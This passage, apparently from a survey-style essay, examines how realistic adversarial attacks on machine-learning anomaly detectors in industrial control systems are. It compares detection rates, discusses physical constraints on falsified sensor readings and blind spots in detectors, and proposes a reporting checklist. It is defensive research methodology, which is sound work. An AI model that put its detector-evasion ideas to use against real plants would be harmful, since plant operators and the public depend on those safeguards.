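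Detectors that learn only from normal data need no examples of attacks, but Kus and colleagues note that they tend to raise more false alarms. In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, Blakely (2026) tested 11 such detectors on Tennessee Eastman and on recordings from a real facility that circulates liquid sodium. Blakely added the same types of false change to both, scaled to each channel's usual range, and allowed a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. With one decision every 30 seconds, that is about three false alarms a day. The tank's classifier decides every second, so the same rate would give about 86 a day.

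| Type of change | Best statistical detector, simulator | Best statistical detector, real facility | Best neural detector, simulator | Best neural detector, real facility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial oscillation in the flow | 100% | 6% | 34% | 1% |
| Control loop pushed towards instability | 100% | 100% | 90% | 1% |
| Slow drift with missing readings | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Replay of earlier readings | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

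The percentages are the share of altered readings that the detector flagged. A neural detector flagged every drifting reading in the simulator but only a tenth at the real facility, even though nobody had tried to hide the drift. An attack that conceals a drift from this detector in simulation may therefore add little at a real plant. But flagging 10% of readings could still be enough to reveal the drift. At one decision every 30 seconds, a drift lasting an hour would produce about 12 alarms, compared with about one every eight hours in normal operation.

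The two processes differ, so the gap may not be due to simulation itself. The facility was also in a steady state for nearly the whole recording, and Blakely expects neural detectors to do better at plants that often start, stop or change products. Detectors that did well in the simulator also tended to do better at the facility, although the link could be due to chance.

### From altered numbers to altered readings

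Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, offer a way to check whether an attack on a model's input could exist in the real world. They worked with Android apps, which a malware detector turns into lists of features, such as the permissions each app requests. An attacker can calculate which features to change, but then has to build a working app with the changed features. Pierazzi and colleagues call the apps the problem space and the lists the feature space. They ask researchers to define four constraints in advance.

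| Constraint | For an app | For the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | The attacker can add code from harmless apps | The attacker can overwrite the level reading, or only shift it |
| Preserved meaning | The app still does its malicious work | Water still leaks while the label is "normal" |
| Plausibility | The app looks ordinary to an analyst | The level agrees with the flows and changes no faster than water could |
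| Robustness to preprocessing | Removing unused code does not undo the attack | Averaging, rounding and rescaling do not undo the attack |

The available transformations describe what the attacker can do with a given level of access. Plausibility covers most of admissibility and part of stealth. The framework does not cover consequence or choice. This omission matters less for malware, because the attacker may only need to evade the detector for the app to do its damage.

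Experiments on stored data assume that an attack changes the sensor readings but not the true state of the plant. This assumption is easy to overlook. In a running plant, the controller reacts to the false readings and can change the true state, so an overflow that the attack was meant to hide may no longer be occurring.

Pierazzi and colleagues write the attacker's task as finding a real change T that minimises

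f(φ(T(z))) = f(x + δ + η).

Here z is the original object, φ turns it into features, and x is the original list of features. A lower f means the model's output more strongly favors the label the attacker wants. δ is the ideal perturbation, and η is the set of side effects of making the change in reality.

Suppose the tank's real level reaches 1,800 millimetres, where the controller should close the inlet, but an attacker makes the sensor report 1,700. The inlet stays open, so the classifier also receives a flow reading of 2.0 litres a second instead of 0, even though the attacker changed only the level reading. An experiment that makes the same change in stored data would miss this side effect, because the recorded flow would still fall to 0.

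They also prove that a real attack can exist only if some permitted change to the features fools the model. If the attacker can produce every permitted change in reality, then any change that fools the model also gives a real attack. This condition is nearly met for digital images, where an attacker can set each pixel separately, but rarely for sensors. Experiments that only change the features are therefore better at ruling attacks out than at proving them possible. If an exhaustive search found no damaging change to a window, even among changes that no real attacker could make, that window would be safe. Ordinary attack software does not search exhaustively, so its failure to find a damaging change is much weaker evidence of safety.

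The formal definition of robustness to preprocessing is too strict for sensor data because it requires preprocessing to leave the altered object unchanged, and averaging or rounding changes almost any reading. For the tank, it makes more sense to require that the label is still wrong after preprocessing.

Researchers can also estimate the constraints from data. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) looks for weighted sums of the readings that stay almost constant in normal operation, and searches only for perturbations that preserve them. The tank's water balance is one such sum. For SWaT and WADI, the method uses only relations learned this way. It could miss a relation that is not a weighted sum, or enforce one that held only by coincidence during the recording.

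### Common arguments for realism

Researchers often point out that their attack changes only a few sensors, which supports the claim that limited access could be enough. The attacks that Zizzo and colleagues built needed an average of 2.87 out of 12 sensors. But an average can mislead, because the attacker may need different sensors each time. If only one particular set of three could hide a given attack, an intruder who controlled three random sensors would have a 1 in 220 chance of controlling the right ones.

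Chebolu and colleagues tested one detector that flagged 82.8% of random changes to a single channel. But when they paired each prediction task with many sets of one to four channels, 64.7% of the pairs had a blind spot, where a small coordinated change could shift the prediction with almost no effect on the detector. This detector used only eight combinations of the 85 numbers, and a version that used all 85 had no such blind spots.

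A small norm, meaning a small overall change, is even weaker evidence about access. Suppose the tank's level has a standard deviation of 400 millimetres over a month. Tariq and colleagues' limit of a tenth of a standard deviation would then allow a change of 40 millimetres, and hiding the thief's leak for a minute takes only 18. A limit that is small relative to the level's usual variation would therefore still let the attacker replace the entire signal that reveals the leak.

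Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, note that researchers disagree about whether norms are meaningful outside images. They built 576 attacks from interchangeable parts and found that the best one depended on the data, the model and the limit on the attacker. Surviving one standard attack under one norm is therefore weak evidence of safety. Formal guarantees could establish safety within a given limit, but Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues found only one for learned detectors, and it is based on how well two series align in time instead of on a physical law.

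An attacker may not need to steal the target model if an attack built on another model also works on it. In the hydraulic study, attacks built with full knowledge of the target shifted its prediction by a median of 0.155 standard units. Attacks built on substitute models shifted it by between 0.058 and 0.156 when the substitute had the same design as the target, and by 0.089 when it had a different design. But all the substitutes were trained on data from the same rig as the target, and an outsider might find that data as hard to get as the model.

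The choice of target models also matters, because an attack that transfers between similar detectors may fail against one that measures something else, while a very simple attack may succeed against it. Ennaji and colleagues point out that the black-box attacks of Erba and colleagues worked across three types of neural network. All three compare readings with expected values. One of Blakely's detectors instead measures how quickly readings change. It separated four types of false change perfectly from normal data, but could not distinguish a constant offset from normal data at all.

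Avoiding queries removes one way of getting caught. The Phantom State Attack does this by changing only the timing of messages. But an attacker who makes no queries may still need weeks of recordings and network access to collect them, and without feedback cannot tell whether the attack is working.

Running an attack live shows that the attacker can calculate the false readings fast enough. It also shows that the attacker could deliver them, but only if the test sends them by a route a real attacker could use. In the live test on WADI, researchers only simulated that route and tried just five manipulations. Even if the five trials were independent, five successes would give 95% confidence only that the true success rate was above 55%. *Baiting AI* criticises an earlier attack method because it was tested only in simulation, and reports tests of its own method on a small plant with an industrial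 controller. But testbed staff usually know that a test is under way, so these tests provide little evidence about unsuspecting operators.

The most demanding tests let the defender adapt. In *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race*, Malikussaid and Sutiyo (2025) used Tennessee Eastman and SWaT to train an attacking program and a defending one against each other in a digital copy of a plant. They credit this training with much of the improvement in detecting new attacks. If an attack still works after such training, it does not depend on the defender being unfamiliar with it. But both programs learn in the same simulation, so the defender may become good only at stopping that attacker. Researchers could check this by leaving a whole family of attacks out of the training, following the method of Kus and colleagues.

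### Eight studies compared

The eight studies below cover every kind of evidence except an authorised test on an operating system. They are not a random sample, because the selection favours work from 2025 and 2026 and studies with enough published detail to judge each condition. The number of gaps in them therefore does not show how common gaps are across the field. "Shown" means the researchers measured the condition, even if only in simulation. "Assumed" means they took it as given for the attacker, and "untested" means they neither measured nor assumed it.

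| Study and evidence | Access | Admissibility | Stealth | Consequence | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan accelerometer tests (2017), commercial device | Shown nearby | Shown | Untested | Shown, false step count | Untested |
| Erba and colleagues (2019), stored data and testbed | Assumed | Shown in part, values from normal ranges | Shown for automatic detectors | Untested | Shown in part, comparison with replay |
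| Tariq and colleagues (2022), stored data | Assumed | Untested | Untested beyond the target | Untested | Untested |
| *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025), stored data | Assumed | Shown in part, learned relations | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Fink and colleagues (2026), software pipeline | Untested, no attacker | Shown for realistic noise | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Chebolu and colleagues (2026), software pipeline | Assumed | Shown for preprocessing | Shown for some attacks | Untested | Untested |
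| ud din and colleagues (2026), simulated loop | Assumed | Shown in simulation | Shown for single-channel checks | Shown in simulation | Untested |
| Arunkumar and colleagues (2026), simulated engines | Assumed | Untested | Shown in part, gradual changes | Shown for an AI agent's orders | Untested |

None of the eight studies shows all five conditions, and it would be a mistake to fill one study's gaps with another's results. The Michigan team showed that sound can reach a sensor and add a crude rhythm to its readings. Tariq and colleagues showed that precise changes to every reading can defeat a detector. These results together don't show that sound can defeat the detector, because nobody has shown that sound can produce such precise changes.

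The evidence is weakest for the claim that real attackers would choose these attacks. Only Erba and colleagues compared their method with one that real attackers have used, replay. They found that replay fails unless the attacker controls nearly all the signals, so an attacker who controls few sensors has a reason to compute false readings instead of replaying recorded ones. They did not compare the time or skill that each method requires.

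### What a paper should report

A study does not have to test every condition, but readers need enough detail to see which ones it tested. Pierazzi and colleagues ask for explicit constraints, Kus and colleagues for tests on unfamiliar attacks, and Blakely for a false-alarm rate fixed in advance. Combined with the five conditions, these suggest a minimum:

1. Where the attacker sits between the sensor and the label, which signals they can read and change, and whether the researchers tested that access or assumed it.
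2. The largest permitted change in physical units, such as millimetres, with a reason that comes from the plant.
3. The point where the researchers inserted the false readings, and the label after the full preprocessing.
4. Whether the readings agree across channels and overlapping windows, and whether the attack used readings that had not yet arrived.
5. The data, model knowledge, queries and working time the attacker needed, and the number of failed attempts.
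6. The detector's performance before the attack, its false alarms per day, the number of separate attacks it caught and how long it took.
7. Results against a measurement the attacker cannot change, and against a defender who has prepared for the attack.
8. What the plant or its operator would have done with the correct label, and what happened with the wrong one.
9. How well a constant value, a replay or another simple method works with the same access.
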